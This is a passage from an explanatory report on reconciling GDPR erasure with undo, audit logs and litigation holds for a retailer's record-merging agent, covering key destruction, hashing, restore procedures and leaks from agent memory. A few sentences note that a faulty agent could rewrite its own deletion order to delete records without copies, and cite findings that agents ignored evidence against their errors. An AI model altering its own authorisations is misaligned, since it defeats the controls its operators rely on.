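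It is less certain whether even proper anonymisation satisfies Article 17, which gives people a right to "erasure". The draft guidelines expressly do not address laws that require a company to erase the original data. In a 2017 case about exam scripts, cited in a footnote to the enforcement report, the CJEU described erasure as the destruction of the scripts. However, the authorities in the enforcement exercise criticised poor anonymisation, not the use of anonymisation itself. Another argument for accepting anonymisation is that if nobody can link the remaining data to Ana, no personal data are left for her right to apply to. But this works only if the retailer anonymises every copy, because an untouched original would still contain her personal data.

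### Destroying a key

Encryption turns readable data into what looks like random characters, and only someone with the right key can turn them back. Key destruction, also known as crypto-shredding, uses this to erase one person's data from many copies at once:

1. When the system first stores a customer's data, it generates a random key for that customer and puts it in a separate key store.
2. It encrypts the customer's fields with that key and saves only the encrypted version, with a random label that shows which key to use.
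3. When staff need the data, for example to reverse a merge, the system fetches the key and decrypts the fields.
4. When the retailer has to erase the customer's data, the system destroys every copy of the key, together with the entry that connects the label to the customer.

A strong key is 256 bits, or 32 bytes, so the keys for a million customers would fit into 32 megabytes. On day 10 the retailer would have to delete Ana's key instead of editing 30 backups of its whole database.

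Encrypting only the before-images would help much less, because the nightly backups also contain Ana's live customer record. It is better to encrypt the data in the customer database itself. If the address field in her live record is already encrypted under her key, a system such as Planarian will copy the encrypted version into its before-image, and every snapshot and backup of the stored data will also contain only the encrypted version.

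The idea dates from 1996, when the computer scientists Dan Boneh and Richard Lipton described a "revocable backup system" that encrypted files before writing them to magnetic tape. To remove a file from every tape, the system erased the file's key, without touching the tapes. This was a new use for encryption, which others had used to protect information from outsiders.

Patrick Stahlberg, Gerome Miklau and Brian Levine showed in 2007 why databases need something similar. They examined several database systems and found that deleted records remained in table storage, in indexes, and in the transaction log, which a database keeps to recover after a crash. Users had little control over how long these remnants lasted. The researchers proposed overwriting deleted records and using encryption to remove old log entries. Without such measures, deleting Ana's row from the retailer's table of before-images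 may leave the same address in the database's own log, which a backup can then copy.

### How the data can survive the key

The most obvious weakness is a second copy of the key. If the retailer includes the key store in its nightly backups, the backup from day 9 contains both Ana's encrypted data and the key. Even if the retailer destroys the live key on day 10, the data can still be read until that backup expires on about day 40, when the data would have disappeared anyway.

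The retailer has to back up its keys, because losing the key store would make every customer's data unreadable. It could back up the keys separately and keep those backups for only two days, so Ana's key would be gone by day 12. But the retailer would then have only two days to notice a fault that damaged the key store, and after that it might lose all its customers' data. Alternatively, it could encrypt each night's copy of the key store under a new master key and destroy the old master keys on schedule. The key backups could then stay where they are, but the retailer would still have to choose how many days' master keys to keep.

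A person may also have copied the key or the readable data before the erasure. An agent that compares addresses has to decrypt them first, so a snapshot of its program memory may contain the decrypted text, and possibly the key. Destroying the key in the key store does not affect such a snapshot, so the retailer still has to delete its snapshots when the merge finishes.

Some records concern more than one person. The merged record contains details of both Ana and a stranger, whereas the before-images of records 5512 and 8830 date from before the merge, so the system can encrypt each under its own customer's key. If the system encrypts the whole merged record under Ana's key, destroying that key to meet her erasure request destroys the stranger's data too. If it encrypts the record so that either customer's key can open it, Ana's data survive until both keys are destroyed. Encrypting each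 field under the key of the person it describes would solve this, but the system would have to know which details belong to whom, which is what the agent got wrong. The retailer should separate the two records before it destroys any key.

Indexes can also leave personal data readable. An index is a sorted list that lets a database find a record quickly. A database can't usefully sort encrypted addresses because they look like random characters, so a retailer that wants to search by street may keep an index of the readable street names. Ana's old address then remains in the index, and in every backup of it, after her key is gone. The retailer can index only the fields it needs to search and leave the index out of the backups, since the database can rebuild it from the records.

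The label on the encrypted data can also identify a person. If the label is "customer 5512" and the retailer must keep an old invoice that names Ana as customer 5512, the retailer can still see that the agent changed something about her at 14:02 on day 0. That is much less than her address, but it is still information about her. A random label avoids this, provided the retailer deletes the entry connecting it to Ana.

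Finally, somebody may find a way to break the encryption. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) warn that even encryption that is perfect today "will be overtaken by time" if the data stay in place indefinitely. Data on a blockchain may stay in place for decades, because a blockchain is a shared database designed so that nobody can change old entries unnoticed. The EDPB wants controllers to assess the risk from future advances, including quantum computers, when they design a system and again at intervals. Controllers should weigh the effort of breaking the encryption against the sensitivity of the data and the danger to the person concerned.

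This risk is small for the retailer's ordinary backups, because someone would have to break the encryption within about 30 days. It is more serious for an archive that lasts ten years, or if a thief has already copied the encrypted backups, since the thief's copy doesn't expire on day 40. Key destruction therefore works best together with an expiry date. With both, Ana's data become unreadable soon after day 10, and the encrypted copies expire by day 40.

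The retailer's agent cannot keep a rollback record when it destroys a key, because any copy that made the action reversible would defeat its purpose. If the agent destroys the wrong customer's key, that customer's data are lost in the live database and in every backup at once, whereas an ordinary deletion error affects only the live record. This is a strong reason to follow the Spanish regulator's suggestion and have a person approve each permanent deletion.

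### Do regulators accept key destruction?

In its blockchain guidelines, the EDPB comes close to accepting that deleting an encryption key counts as deleting the data. It says that if personal data are encrypted before they are stored on a blockchain, deleting the key makes them unintelligible, at least until someone breaks the encryption, and unless the key has already leaked. When a person asks for erasure, the EDPB wants the controller to be able to make the data on the blockchain effectively anonymous, which requires deleting any information outside the blockchain that could identify the person.

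However, in the same guidelines the EDPB repeats that "encrypted personal data is still personal data". This is plainly true while the key exists, but the EDPB doesn't explicitly say that the data stop being personal once the key is gone. It also advises against putting encrypted personal data on a blockchain, because erasure requests are then technically demanding to grant. If a company doesn't need a blockchain's strong protection against changes, it should use another tool.

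Companies asked for a clearer answer when the EDPB consulted the public on an earlier version of the guidelines. Athenas Zephyr Consulting wanted guidance on when destroying a key or a similar secret makes data irreversibly anonymous. In its report on the consultation, the EDPB (2026) treated it as a misinterpretation of the guidelines to ask that particular cryptographic methods be recognised as fully compliant. The EDPB was not necessarily rejecting those methods. A method can't be compliant in general if compliance depends on whether a spare key exists somewhere, and the EDPB would have to examine each company's system to know that.

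In its draft anonymisation guidelines, the EDPB similarly says that encryption can support anonymisation but differs from it, because encryption is designed to be reversible. A company must therefore check whether anyone with access to the data could decrypt it by means they are reasonably likely to use, even if they don't have the key now. The likelihood of success must be insignificant but need not be zero, which is also the court's standard in the SRB case. If the likelihood later rises above that level, the data becomes personal data again and the company is responsible for it.

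The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recognises "cryptographic erase" in SP 800-88, its guidelines on clearing data from storage devices, last revised in September 2025. In the 2014 edition, NIST already warned against relying on this method if the device had held sensitive data before encryption was switched on, or if the key had backup copies and the organisation wasn't confident about how and where they were kept. NIST wrote the guidelines for whole devices that an organisation wants to reuse or throw away, and they don't interpret the GDPR, but they are a useful checklist. For example, a retailer that introduces encryption halfway through the year will still have older backups containing readable addresses.

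The retailer has no good reason to rely on key destruction for data it can delete in the ordinary way. It can quickly remove Ana's row from the undo store, and then nobody can dispute whether the row is anonymous. Key destruction is most useful for backups and snapshots that the retailer can't safely edit. Regulators that already tolerate readable data in closed backups for 30 days have little reason to object to unreadable data there. Key destruction may also help with the Polish regulator, which wants companies to choose backup systems that make erasure possible, but that regulator has not said whether destroying the key would be enough.

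### Keys that the retailer has to keep

Preserving encrypted evidence requires preserving its key. On day 25 the retailer moves Ellen's before-image to a locked store because of her lawsuit. If the system automatically destroys the keys for old before-images on day 30, the retailer will still have the file but nobody will be able to read it, and a court could treat this like any other loss of evidence. The litigation hold must therefore cover Ellen's key, her former husband's key and the program that deletes keys.

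An order as broad as the one against OpenAI would probably stop the retailer from destroying more customers' keys, but it couldn't restore Ana's key, which the retailer destroyed on day 10. A securities broker that relies on an audit trail under Rule 17a-4 must likewise keep its keys for as long as it must be able to re-create the records.

### Why a hashed phone number is easy to recover

Companies often replace names and phone numbers in their logs with hashes. A hash function calculates a code of fixed length from any piece of data, and the same input always gives the same code. Nobody can run a good hash function backwards, but a hashed phone number is still not anonymous, because an attacker can hash every possible phone number and see which one matches.

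Suppose Ana has a Spanish mobile number. Spanish mobile numbers have nine digits and begin with 6 or 7, so there are at most 200 million of them. A computer that calculates 100 million hashes per second, a modest rate for a graphics card, can hash them all in two seconds. The same hashes can be checked against everyone in the log, so those two seconds are enough to find the numbers of all 4,000 customers with faulty merges, if they also have Spanish mobiles.

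Adding a random value, known as a salt, to each phone number before hashing makes this slower, because the attacker can no longer use one list for everybody. But if the log stores each salt beside its hash, as password systems commonly do, the attacker can include the salt in each guess. Working through 4,000 customers would then take at most 8,000 seconds, or a little over two hours.

Guessing becomes impractical if the random value is long and secret. A 128-bit value has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, and the same computer would need around 10²³ years to test one phone number with all of them. While the retailer keeps the secret value, it can check whether an entry belongs to Ana, so the hash is still her personal data. Once the retailer destroys the value, no one, including the retailer, can make that connection. The EDPB agrees that the hash then "should not be linkable to the original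 data", provided the hash function is still sound and the secret was well chosen and never leaked.

This protection depends on the limits of real computers. A common type of hash has about 2²⁵⁶ possible codes, but there are only about 2¹⁵⁶ combinations of a Spanish mobile number and a 128-bit secret. Almost certainly, then, only the true combination produces Ana's hash, and someone with unlimited computing power could find it. A stronger tool, called a perfectly hiding commitment, prevents this because every possible phone number fits the stored code equally well with some secret value. Once the original number and the secret are gone, nobody can tell which number was the right one, even with unlimited computing power. The EDPB describes the remaining code as useless, since nobody can recover or even recognise the original data from it.

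The retailer must also decide how many secrets to use. If it uses a single secret for the whole log, it can't erase Ana's link without breaking everyone else's. If it uses one secret per customer, her phone number produces the same code in every entry. Even after the retailer destroys her secret, anyone can still see that the same unnamed person had her address changed on day 0, complained on day 4 and returned a lamp on day 7. That history might be enough to identify her. A separate secret for each entry avoids this because her code is different each time. At 16 bytes each, a million secrets take up only 16 megabytes.

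### A log that stays checkable after an erasure

An audit log is more convincing if nobody can alter it unnoticed. A common way to achieve this is to chain the entries by calculating each entry's hash from its contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone later changes the time in entry 3, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it.

This protection also gets in the way of erasure. Suppose entry 214 says that the agent merged records 5512 and 8830. If the retailer deletes those numbers on day 10, entry 214 fails the check, and an auditor can't tell a lawful erasure from a cover-up. The retailer can avoid this by keeping the personal details outside the chain from the start:

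1. The program puts the record numbers in a separate table, with a new random secret.
2. It hashes the details and the secret together. The result is a commitment, a code that fixes what the details were without revealing them.
3. It writes the time, the type of action, the agent's name and the commitment into entry 214.
4. It calculates the link for entry 214 from this text and the previous entry's link.

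Before day 10, an auditor can hash the details and the secret from the separate table and confirm that the result matches the commitment. To erase Ana's data, the retailer deletes the details and the secret. The text of entry 214 doesn't change, so every link still matches. The auditor can still see that the agent merged two records at 14:02 and that nobody has altered the entry since, but can no longer find out whose records they were. The EDPB describes the same result for blockchains, where an anonymised entry has "lost all its semantics" but still allows people to verify the others.

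The entry mentions two customers, so the program should give each a separate commitment with its own secret. The retailer can then erase Ana's details and keep the stranger's. It can treat the name of the employee who started the job the same way, because the employee has data protection rights too.

Under this design, a dishonest manager could delete the details of an embarrassing entry and call it an erasure. The retailer can guard against that by adding a new entry for each erasure, with the date and the reason, but the new entry can make the person identifiable again. If the log shows that someone erased the details of entry 214 on day 10, and the retailer's files contain only one erasure request from that day, Ana's, then entry 214 must be about her. Most controllers receive few erasure requests, so the retailer can't count on other people's requests to hide hers. As long as it keeps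 her request as proof that it complied, it should treat entry 214 as personal data, though of a very limited kind, and be able to justify keeping that entry.

A chain by itself also doesn't stop the company that runs it from cheating. The retailer could change entry 3 and recalculate every later link. To make such changes detectable, it can send the latest link to an outside auditor each evening. The auditor receives only 32 bytes and can't learn anything about a customer from them. If the retailer later changes that day's entries, the recalculated link won't match the auditor's copy.

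With this arrangement the retailer doesn't need a blockchain. It can also start a new chain each month and delete each old one when its retention period ends. The EDPB rejects the assumption that data may stay for as long as a blockchain exists, and the same objection would apply to a single log that grows forever. If the retailer keeps its logs for six months, it can delete the chain that contains entry 214 about six months after that chain's last entry, which removes the last trace of Ana's merge from the log.

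## How can old data be restored without bringing back what was erased?

Deleting Ana's data on day 10 achieves little if the retailer's next rollback restores them. To prevent this, the retailer can restore old data to a closed copy, delete everything it has erased since those data were saved, and then update its live system. This requires an erasure list, a minimal record of what the retailer has erased. The method is harder to apply when the agent's own task is to delete someone's data, because a copy kept in case the deletion was a mistake would preserve the data that the retailer was asked to erase.

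### How an undo recreates an erased record

Suppose the retailer deletes Ana's live record on day 10 but forgets to delete her before-image. When it reverses the 4,000 faulty merges on day 20, the undo program writes her name and old address back into the customer database. That night's backup copies them and keeps them until day 50, ten days after the date the retailer gave her. Other software will treat her as a customer again. Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri (2026) report in *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* that Sweden's regulator reprimanded Rebtel Networks for continuing to send marketing emails after granting an erasure request. Rebtel had failed to pass the deletion on to all its systems, but a careless rollback could have the same result.

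The undo program needs the erasure list because it can't just skip customers who no longer have a live record. When the agent merges two records, it keeps one and removes the other, so undoing the merge means recreating the removed record. Without the list, if record 5512 is missing on day 20, the program can't determine whether the merge or an erasure removed it.

Restoring a whole snapshot does more damage because it brings back the data of everyone the retailer has erased since the snapshot was taken and wipes out later corrections. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested undo methods on files that someone else had edited after an agent changed them. Restoring the whole file destroyed the later edit in all eight cases. Another program compared the saved version with both edits. It removed only the agent's change in the four cases where the edits were in separate paragraphs,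 and left the file unchanged in the four where they were on the same line.

The researchers also tried a database command that restores an old value only if nobody has changed the row since the agent did. When someone had, the command left the newer value in place. These tests were small, used artificial data and included no simultaneous edits. The later changes were edits and additions, not erasures. The command should leave an erased record alone, because it would find no row to change. It would not help with a merge, where the program has to create a row.

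### The restore procedure

The retailer can reverse the merge safely in six steps:

1. **Pause.** Stop the agent from changing the affected records, and suspend the job that deletes their before-images.
2. **Restore into isolation.** Load the old data into a separate database that the agent and other business software can't reach. Leave this database out of the nightly backups.
3. **Apply the erasure list.** Delete everything on the list that the retailer erased after the copy was made. Repeat any scheduled deletions from the same period, and mark again any records under restriction.
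4. **Check.** Search for each listed record and confirm that none remains. Compare the old data with the live database to find changes customers have made since the merge.
5. **Release.** Apply the list once more, then copy only the necessary fields to the live database.
6. **Clean up.** Delete the isolated database and record the restore in the audit log.

Scheduled deletions matter because many people never ask for erasure. If the retailer deletes customers' data after two years without an order, the restore on day 20 must not bring back the data of someone who reached that limit on day 12. Applying the list again in step 5 covers anyone who asks for erasure while staff are checking the data.

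A person or a simple program should do the check, not the agent that made the mistake. Searching for a list of record numbers doesn't require a language model. Wang and colleagues found that 72% of the failed agent runs they examined contained evidence against the error before they failed. In 88% of those, no agent acted on the evidence. These percentages are approximate because a language model did the labelling.

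Copying only the necessary fields is safer than putting the restored database into service, because deleted records can leave remnants in a database. The retailer destroys these remnants along with the isolated database in step 6.

The procedure can be quick. In a test of Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine, Sun and colleagues restored a snapshot of 36 million posts, about 33 gigabytes, in roughly 12 minutes. Creating a new snapshot after the deletions took another 12 minutes. At that speed, removing Ana from 30 nightly backups of the same size would take about 12 hours of machine time. Machine time alone is therefore a weak reason to leave backups unedited, although editing can still damage them.

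### What the erasure list contains

Ana's entry could consist of three items:

- record 5512, and the fields in record 8830 that came from it;
- the date of the erasure, day 10;
- the date on which to delete the entry, day 40.

The entry contains no name, address or reason for the request. The retailer should add the entry to the list before deleting the live record. If the system fails between the two steps, the list contains an entry that isn't needed yet, which is harmless. If the retailer deleted the record first, a failure could leave Ana's data deleted but unlisted, and a later restore would bring it back.

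Record numbers work better here than email addresses. If Ana opens a new account on day 15, she gets a new number, so a restore won't delete that account. But the retailer must never reuse a number. Suppose a customer joined on day 5 as number 9001 and had her data erased on day 10. If the retailer restores the whole database to day 4, the counter that issues numbers also goes back, and the next new customer may get number 9001. A later restore could then delete that customer's data. Long random numbers avoid this problem because they don't depend on a counter.

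The list can only repeat what staff did on day 10. If they overlooked a note in a neighbour's record that says "leave parcels with Ana", the entry for record 5512 won't cover it. The original search must therefore include free text as well as Ana's own record.

The erasure list is itself personal data as long as the retailer can connect number 5512 to Ana, which it can do by opening an old backup. This is a common objection to keeping a list, and Sun and colleagues report that Belgium's regulator reprimanded a company in 2022 for logging too much information about erasure requests. But a company that logs nothing can't stop erased data from returning, and for this reason the EDPB advises companies that leave backups unedited to keep track of requests. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep entries short and give them an expiry date, rather than to have no list.

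The retailer should keep each entry until the last copy that could restore that person's data is gone. It can delete Ana's entry on day 40, when the last nightly backup with her data expires. If it kept monthly backups for a year, it would need her entry for a year too. It should store the list separately from Ana's letter and its reply, which contain her name. It may need that correspondence for longer to prove that it complied, but staff who restore a database don't need to see it.

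Ana might also ask the retailer to erase the entry. The retailer can reply that the entry keeps her other data from returning and will be erased on day 40. It is better to explain this in the day 12 letter, because regulators have fined or warned several companies for not giving people such explanations. Sun and colleagues mention one in Belgium that logged all erasure requests and would not erase the log itself.

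### Days 10 and 20 at the retailer

On day 10 an employee confirms Ana's identity and finds that the agent merged her record, 5512, with a stranger's, 8830. The employee adds Ana to the erasure list, then uses the before-images to separate the two records, which restores the stranger's correct details. The employee then deletes Ana's live data, her before-image and the details that connect her to the audit log. The employee does not open the nightly backups during any of this.

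This discovery should also prompt a wider check. The agent got 4,000 of its 60,000 merges wrong, or one in 15. If the employee had checked 100 random merges, the chance of finding at least one other mistake would have been about 99.9%, and the retailer could have started the repair on day 10 instead of day 20.

On day 20 the retailer follows the restore procedure for the merge, which affected 4,000 customers. It leaves out Ana, and the stranger's record is already correct. Suppose 200 of the other 3,998 have given the retailer a new address since day 0. The program keeps those new addresses and restores the old ones for the remaining 3,798. If the employee had forgotten to delete Ana's before-image on day 10, checking the erasure list would now prevent it from being restored.

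Staff release the corrections in batches and keep the before-images until they have checked each batch, so Ellen's is still there when she sues on day 25. The stores then look like this:

| Store | Ana after day 10 | Ana after the repair | The other affected customers after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live database | Nothing | Nothing | Correct old details, or newer ones that customers supplied |
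| Undo store | Nothing | Nothing | Before-images until staff finish checking, at the latest day 30 unless a lawsuit or open complaint requires more time |
| Agent's snapshots | Nothing, because the retailer deleted them on day 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Nightly backups | Her data in 30 backups | Her data in about 20, the last of which expires on day 40 | Faulty details in backups from day 0 until the repair, correct ones in the others |
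| Audit log | A merge, without her record number | The same entry | The merge and its reversal |
| Erasure list | Her record number until day 40 | The same entry | No entry unless they also asked for erasure |

### Storing less for undo

Saving only the fields that the agent changes keeps the undo store small, but this works only for records that still exist. When a merge removes a record, the undo program needs the whole record to recreate it.

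A system can sometimes store a reversing operation instead of the old data. Suppose a customer has 100 loyalty points, the agent wrongly adds 10, and the customer spends 30, leaving 80. A stored instruction to subtract 10 gives the correct balance of 70, whereas restoring the original balance of 100 would give back the 30 points the customer spent. The instruction also reveals less because it doesn't contain the balance. An instruction to reverse an address change doesn't have this privacy benefit, because it has to include the old address.

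For this merge, linking the records would be better than keeping any kind of before-image. The agent would add a link marking records 5512 and 8830 as belonging to the same customer, without overwriting either one. The retailer could then undo the merge by removing the link, or erase Ana's data by deleting record 5512 and the link. The stranger's record would stay intact throughout. The duplicates would remain in the live database until the retailer was confident enough to combine them, and its software would have to choose which address to use in the meantime. But the retailer wouldn't need a second copy of either address to undo the merge.

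### Keeping undo, audit and evidence apart

Some agent systems already keep the records they use for undo separate from their records of what happened. *L3M* (2026) describes software that runs agents and keeps both a log that nobody can rewrite and a separate undo journal. When an operator returns an agent to an earlier point, the software adds a marker to the log and restores the changed files from the journal. The undo therefore leaves the history intact, and a company could in principle delete the journal much sooner than the log.

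Separating the undo journal from the log doesn't remove personal data from the log, however. In *L3M*, an operator can start a new agent from any point in another agent's log, and the new agent inherits the transcript up to that point. If the transcript contains customers' addresses, deleting the undo journal won't erase them. The retailer needs a log that refers to personal data without including it.

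Waghmare and Sufi's system requires the audit record to reference any copy the system relies on for undo, and requires a stated retention period for that copy. If the retailer uses random references, its entry for a merge can point to a before-image without repeating any of the content. After the retailer deletes Ana's before-image, the reference no longer points to anything, but the entry still shows that the agent merged two records.

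Evidence for a lawsuit belongs in a third store, so that a litigation hold doesn't freeze the others. A company that uses a shared store is also more likely to keep everything for the longest period that any of it requires. The EDPB describes a controller that did this because it couldn't work out which periods applied to which uses of its data. The EDPB recommends as good practice a "data deletion matrix" that lists each type of data with its legal basis and retention period. The retailer's matrix could be short, with before-images kept for 30 days, audit entries for six months, evidence until the case ends, and erasure-list entries until the last relevant backup expires.

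### Facebook's restoration logs

The most detailed figures on reversing mistaken deletions come from Facebook. *DELF* (Cohn-Gordon, Damaskinos and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that the company built to manage deletions on Facebook, Instagram and its dating service. Human programmers made the mistakes that the system dealt with, but an agent that deletes records in bulk could make similar ones.

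Programmers who use DELF must specify in advance what happens to linked data when someone deletes an item. For example, deleting an account should also delete the photos its owner created, but removing a "like" should keep the photo. DELF hides the main item immediately and then processes the linked data. It copies everything it deletes into a restoration log.

DELF undoes a deletion by going through the log in reverse order. It restores an account's phone number before the account itself, and doesn't restore the account if another user has since claimed the number. Users can't see an item until DELF has restored the data it depends on.

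Facebook keeps each log entry for 90 days. The storage systems that hold the log make their own backups, which would keep the entries longer, so the company encrypts the entries and keeps the keys for only 90 days.

DELF found many mistakes before they affected users. Between May 2018 and April 2019, it detected 3,266 cases in which programmers had not arranged for links between data to be deleted. When deletion rules were optional at Instagram, programmers left them out for 56 of 70 new types of link. Once Facebook required a rule, programmers chose the right one for 326 of 334 types in a four-day sample. Of the eight errors, five would have deleted too much and three would have kept too much.

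Cohn-Gordon and colleagues also examined 21 incidents between February and December 2019 in which the company used the logs to recover data. In April a programmer trying to remove invalid records deleted about 100 million records of users' devices. Alerts revealed the mistake the same day, and two engineers restored the records in 12 hours. Without such logs, recovery was much slower. In July 2018 the company discovered a bug that had deleted hundreds of millions of videos. More than ten teams spent 70 days restoring them from backups, but could not recover some because the bug was older than the backups.

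DELF also slows deletion, adding 29% to the time it took in a test with efficient settings. More importantly for privacy, it makes a copy for every deletion, including those that users request. The 90-day period comes from Facebook's own deletion policy, which isn't evidence that it satisfies Article 17 of the GDPR. The usual excuse for leaving data in backups, that backups are hard to edit, would be weak here because DELF indexes its log entries so that staff can find them quickly. To keep Ana's record for 90 days after erasing it, the retailer would need a better reason than the chance that someone had made a mistake.

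### When the agent carries out the deletion

An agent that can delete records needs a way to undo deletions. *Parallax* (2026), a security design for agents, saves the state of a file or database before any destructive action. This would protect the retailer if the agent misunderstood an instruction to remove duplicates and deleted genuine customers' records. But when the agent carries out Ana's erasure request, Parallax would also save a copy of her record, because the delete command looks the same.

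Another Facebook incident suggests a solution. In October 2019 a change at Instagram linked each shared photo to a new discussion thread. If the person who shared the photo deleted the thread, the system also deleted the original photo, even if it belonged to someone else. Users deleted about 17,000 photos this way. Instagram needed copies of the photos, because their owners had not asked to delete them, but it had much less reason to keep the threads that users had deliberately deleted.

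The retailer can make the same distinction. Before the agent starts, an employee checks Ana's request and issues an erasure order listing the records to delete. The undo system saves no copies of those records, but it copies anything else the agent deletes. The retailer can therefore restore record 5513 if the agent deletes it by mistake, while deleting record 5512 as instructed leaves no new copy.

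The agent must not be able to change the order. Otherwise, a faulty agent could add thousands of records to it and delete them without any copies, or leave Ana's record off so that the system saves it. Datatilsynet, the Danish regulator, asks companies how they authorise employees to delete data manually, and a company should be able to answer the same question about its agents. Limiting the size of an order also helps. If an order for one customer covers 500 records, the program should stop and ask an employee.

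The deletion order could still be wrong, for example if two customers have the same name. The retailer can hide the record for a day or two before deleting it, so that someone can notice the mistake. Deletion must then follow automatically. Sun and colleagues report that France's regulator fined the online retailer Brico Privé €500,000 for deactivating accounts in response to erasure requests while keeping the data.

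An operator may later need to undo other work the agent did on the same day. If the agent handled 500 tasks on day 10 and one was Ana's erasure, restoring everything to that morning would bring her data back and remove the agent's record of having deleted it. The erasure list and the order must therefore be stored where the rollback can't change them.

### Undo windows of 7, 30 and 180 days

With a 7-day undo window, Ana's before-image has already expired when she writes on day 10. The retailer has less to erase, but it can't use the before-image to separate her details from the stranger's. On day 20 it has no before-images for the other customers either. It can still extract their old addresses by restoring the backup from the night before the merge, which is kept until about day 29. That backup also contains any data the retailer has erased since it was made, so the erasure list matters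 more with a short window. If the backups also lasted only seven days, the retailer would have to ask thousands of customers for their addresses.

With a 30-day window, the retailer can make the repair described above using only the affected records. Extending the window to 180 days would not affect Ana, because the retailer deletes her before-image on day 10 either way. But the old details of customers who never ask for erasure would stay in the undo store for six months and in nightly backups of that store until about day 210. These copies would also become less useful as customers moved house or corrected their own records.

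Facebook's incidents suggest how much a longer window can help. The company noticed the missing device records on the same day and the missing Instagram photos within ten days. It took 100 days to notice the bug that deleted videos in 2018, and another such bug went undetected for two years. A 30-day window would have covered the first two incidents, and a 180-day window the first three. These are only four examples, and Facebook's products differ greatly from a shop's customer list. A customer whose parcel goes to the wrong house will usually complain within weeks, so the retailer has little reason to choose 180 days for addresses.

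### Comparing the designs

Separate stores and an erasure list meet all four needs best, but the retailer can combine them with most of the other designs. It could link records where possible, save only the changed fields where that is enough, and keep whole rows only for records the agent removes.

| Design | Undo | Erasure | Audit | Litigation hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole snapshots | Restores everything but destroys later changes | Often can't remove one person | Shows past data but not who acted | Preserves many unrelated people's data |
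| Whole-row before-images | Reverses changes and deletions | Easy by record number | Needs a separate log of who acted | Easy to select, but includes unnecessary fields |
| Changed fields only | Reverses changes but can't recreate a deleted record | Easy, with less data to find | Needs a separate log of who acted | Easy to select, but may lack context |
| Reversing operations | Works well for sums and links, with no benefit for replaced text | Leaves little to erase | Shows what changed | May not show the original data |
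| Seven-day undo window | Fails if staff find the mistake later | Most copies expire before a request is due for an answer | No effect on a separate log | Evidence may expire before a lawsuit is likely |
| Restoration log for every deletion, as in DELF | Reverses mistaken deletions for 90 days | Keeps data that people asked to have erased | Shows what the system deleted | Must preserve the keys as well as the log |
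| Content apart from the event log | Needs a separate undo store | Can remove content without breaking the log | Keeps the history but may lose the details | Must preserve relevant content before it expires |
| Separate stores with an erasure list | Works within the undo window | Keeps erased data from returning | Keeps a minimal log for its own period | Holds only the relevant records |

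## What happens to copies in an agent's memory and in other companies' systems?

Deleting Ana's customer record doesn't delete what the retailer's agent has written about her in its own memory or sent to other companies. In experiments, agents often revealed deleted information because they had already copied it into summaries. The retailer therefore has to trace those copies, instruct its suppliers to delete theirs and tell other companies about the erasure. Even then, it can't truthfully tell Ana that everything is gone, because some copies expire later and other companies may have their own reasons to keep her data.

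### Where one merge leaves Ana's data

Suppose the merge agent runs on the retailer's servers but uses a language model from OpenAI. On day 0 it sends records 5512 and 8830 to the model to check whether they belong to the same person, and the model wrongly matches them. The agent sends the new address to an address-checking service to confirm that it exists, merges the records and sends the address to a courier for a parcel about to leave. It then writes a note in its long-term memory that Ana also appears as record 8830. In the evening it summarises the day's merges.

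Ana's name is now in the note, the summary and probably a search index, which represents each text as a list of numbers so that the agent can find notes with a similar meaning. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) points out that someone can largely reconstruct a text from these numbers, so the index is a copy too. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), copies can also be in raw conversation logs, lessons the agent has drawn from its work, stores it shares with other agents, and audit records.

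Some memory systems keep old content on purpose. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Kumiho, which keeps every old version of a memory but leaves outdated ones out of normal searches. This is useful for audits, but a customer's data would remain stored after the agent stopped finding it. Ding and colleagues observe that forgetting in agent systems often works this way and does not erase the data.

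### Why deleted information comes back

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a made-up secret, let the system summarise its memory and then deleted the original message. A second agent went through the same steps without seeing the secret. The researchers then asked each agent one direct question. In two sets of 200 secrets, the first agent revealed 68% of the secrets in one set and 64% in the other, while the second agent revealed none.

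The figures are high partly because the summaries in the test repeated the original messages word for word. A real summary might leave the secret out. But in another test, where the memory held each code only as three parts in separate entries, three AI models still reassembled between 62% and 99% of the codes. Recovery fell to zero once the researchers removed everything that came from the deleted message. They could do this because they had a complete record of which message had gone into which entry. Ding and colleagues warn that systems which condense their memory into summaries often destroy that record.

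Ameur and colleagues let a model write its own memory. They planted 71 secrets, such as a door code, in ten long conversations, and the model copied 60 of them exactly into its notes. The researchers then deleted the messages containing the secrets and searched all the stored files, using any remaining encryption keys. After ordinary deletion, they recovered 70 of the 71 secrets. When they encrypted each message and note under its own key and destroyed the messages' keys, they still recovered 67, because the notes had their own keys.

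They recovered none with their own system, Linera, which calculates each note's key from the keys of everything in the model's context when it wrote the note. Destroying a message's key therefore makes every note based on that message unreadable, without anyone having to find the notes first. This includes notes based on it indirectly, through other notes, and copies in backups.

Linera also destroys notes that only might contain the secret. If someone deletes a random share *p* of all messages, a note based on *f* messages survives with a probability of about (1 − *p*)^*f*. When *p* is 1%, a note based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and one based on 100 messages has a 37% chance. In the experiment, deleting 1% of the messages destroyed 73% of the notes when the model summarised whole conversations, but only 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. The system can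 rewrite lost notes from the remaining messages. With whole-conversation summaries, this took 19 minutes and restored the agent's question-answering score to its earlier level.

The retailer's agent should therefore write a separate note for each merge. If it summarised all 60,000 merges in one text, a single erasure request would make the whole summary suspect. Ideally, the notes would contain record numbers and no names or addresses. Recording which customers each note came from also helps with undoing merges, because on day 20 the retailer has to find and remove every note that treats two strangers as one person.

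Deleting a memory can create a copy of it. Ameur and colleagues found that mem0, an open-source memory tool, writes the text of each deleted memory into a history table. In one test, they asked it to delete 20 memories, and six secrets were still in the table afterwards. The table works like a store of before-images, and an operator who has never looked for it won't know to clear it.

### Asking the agent to forget

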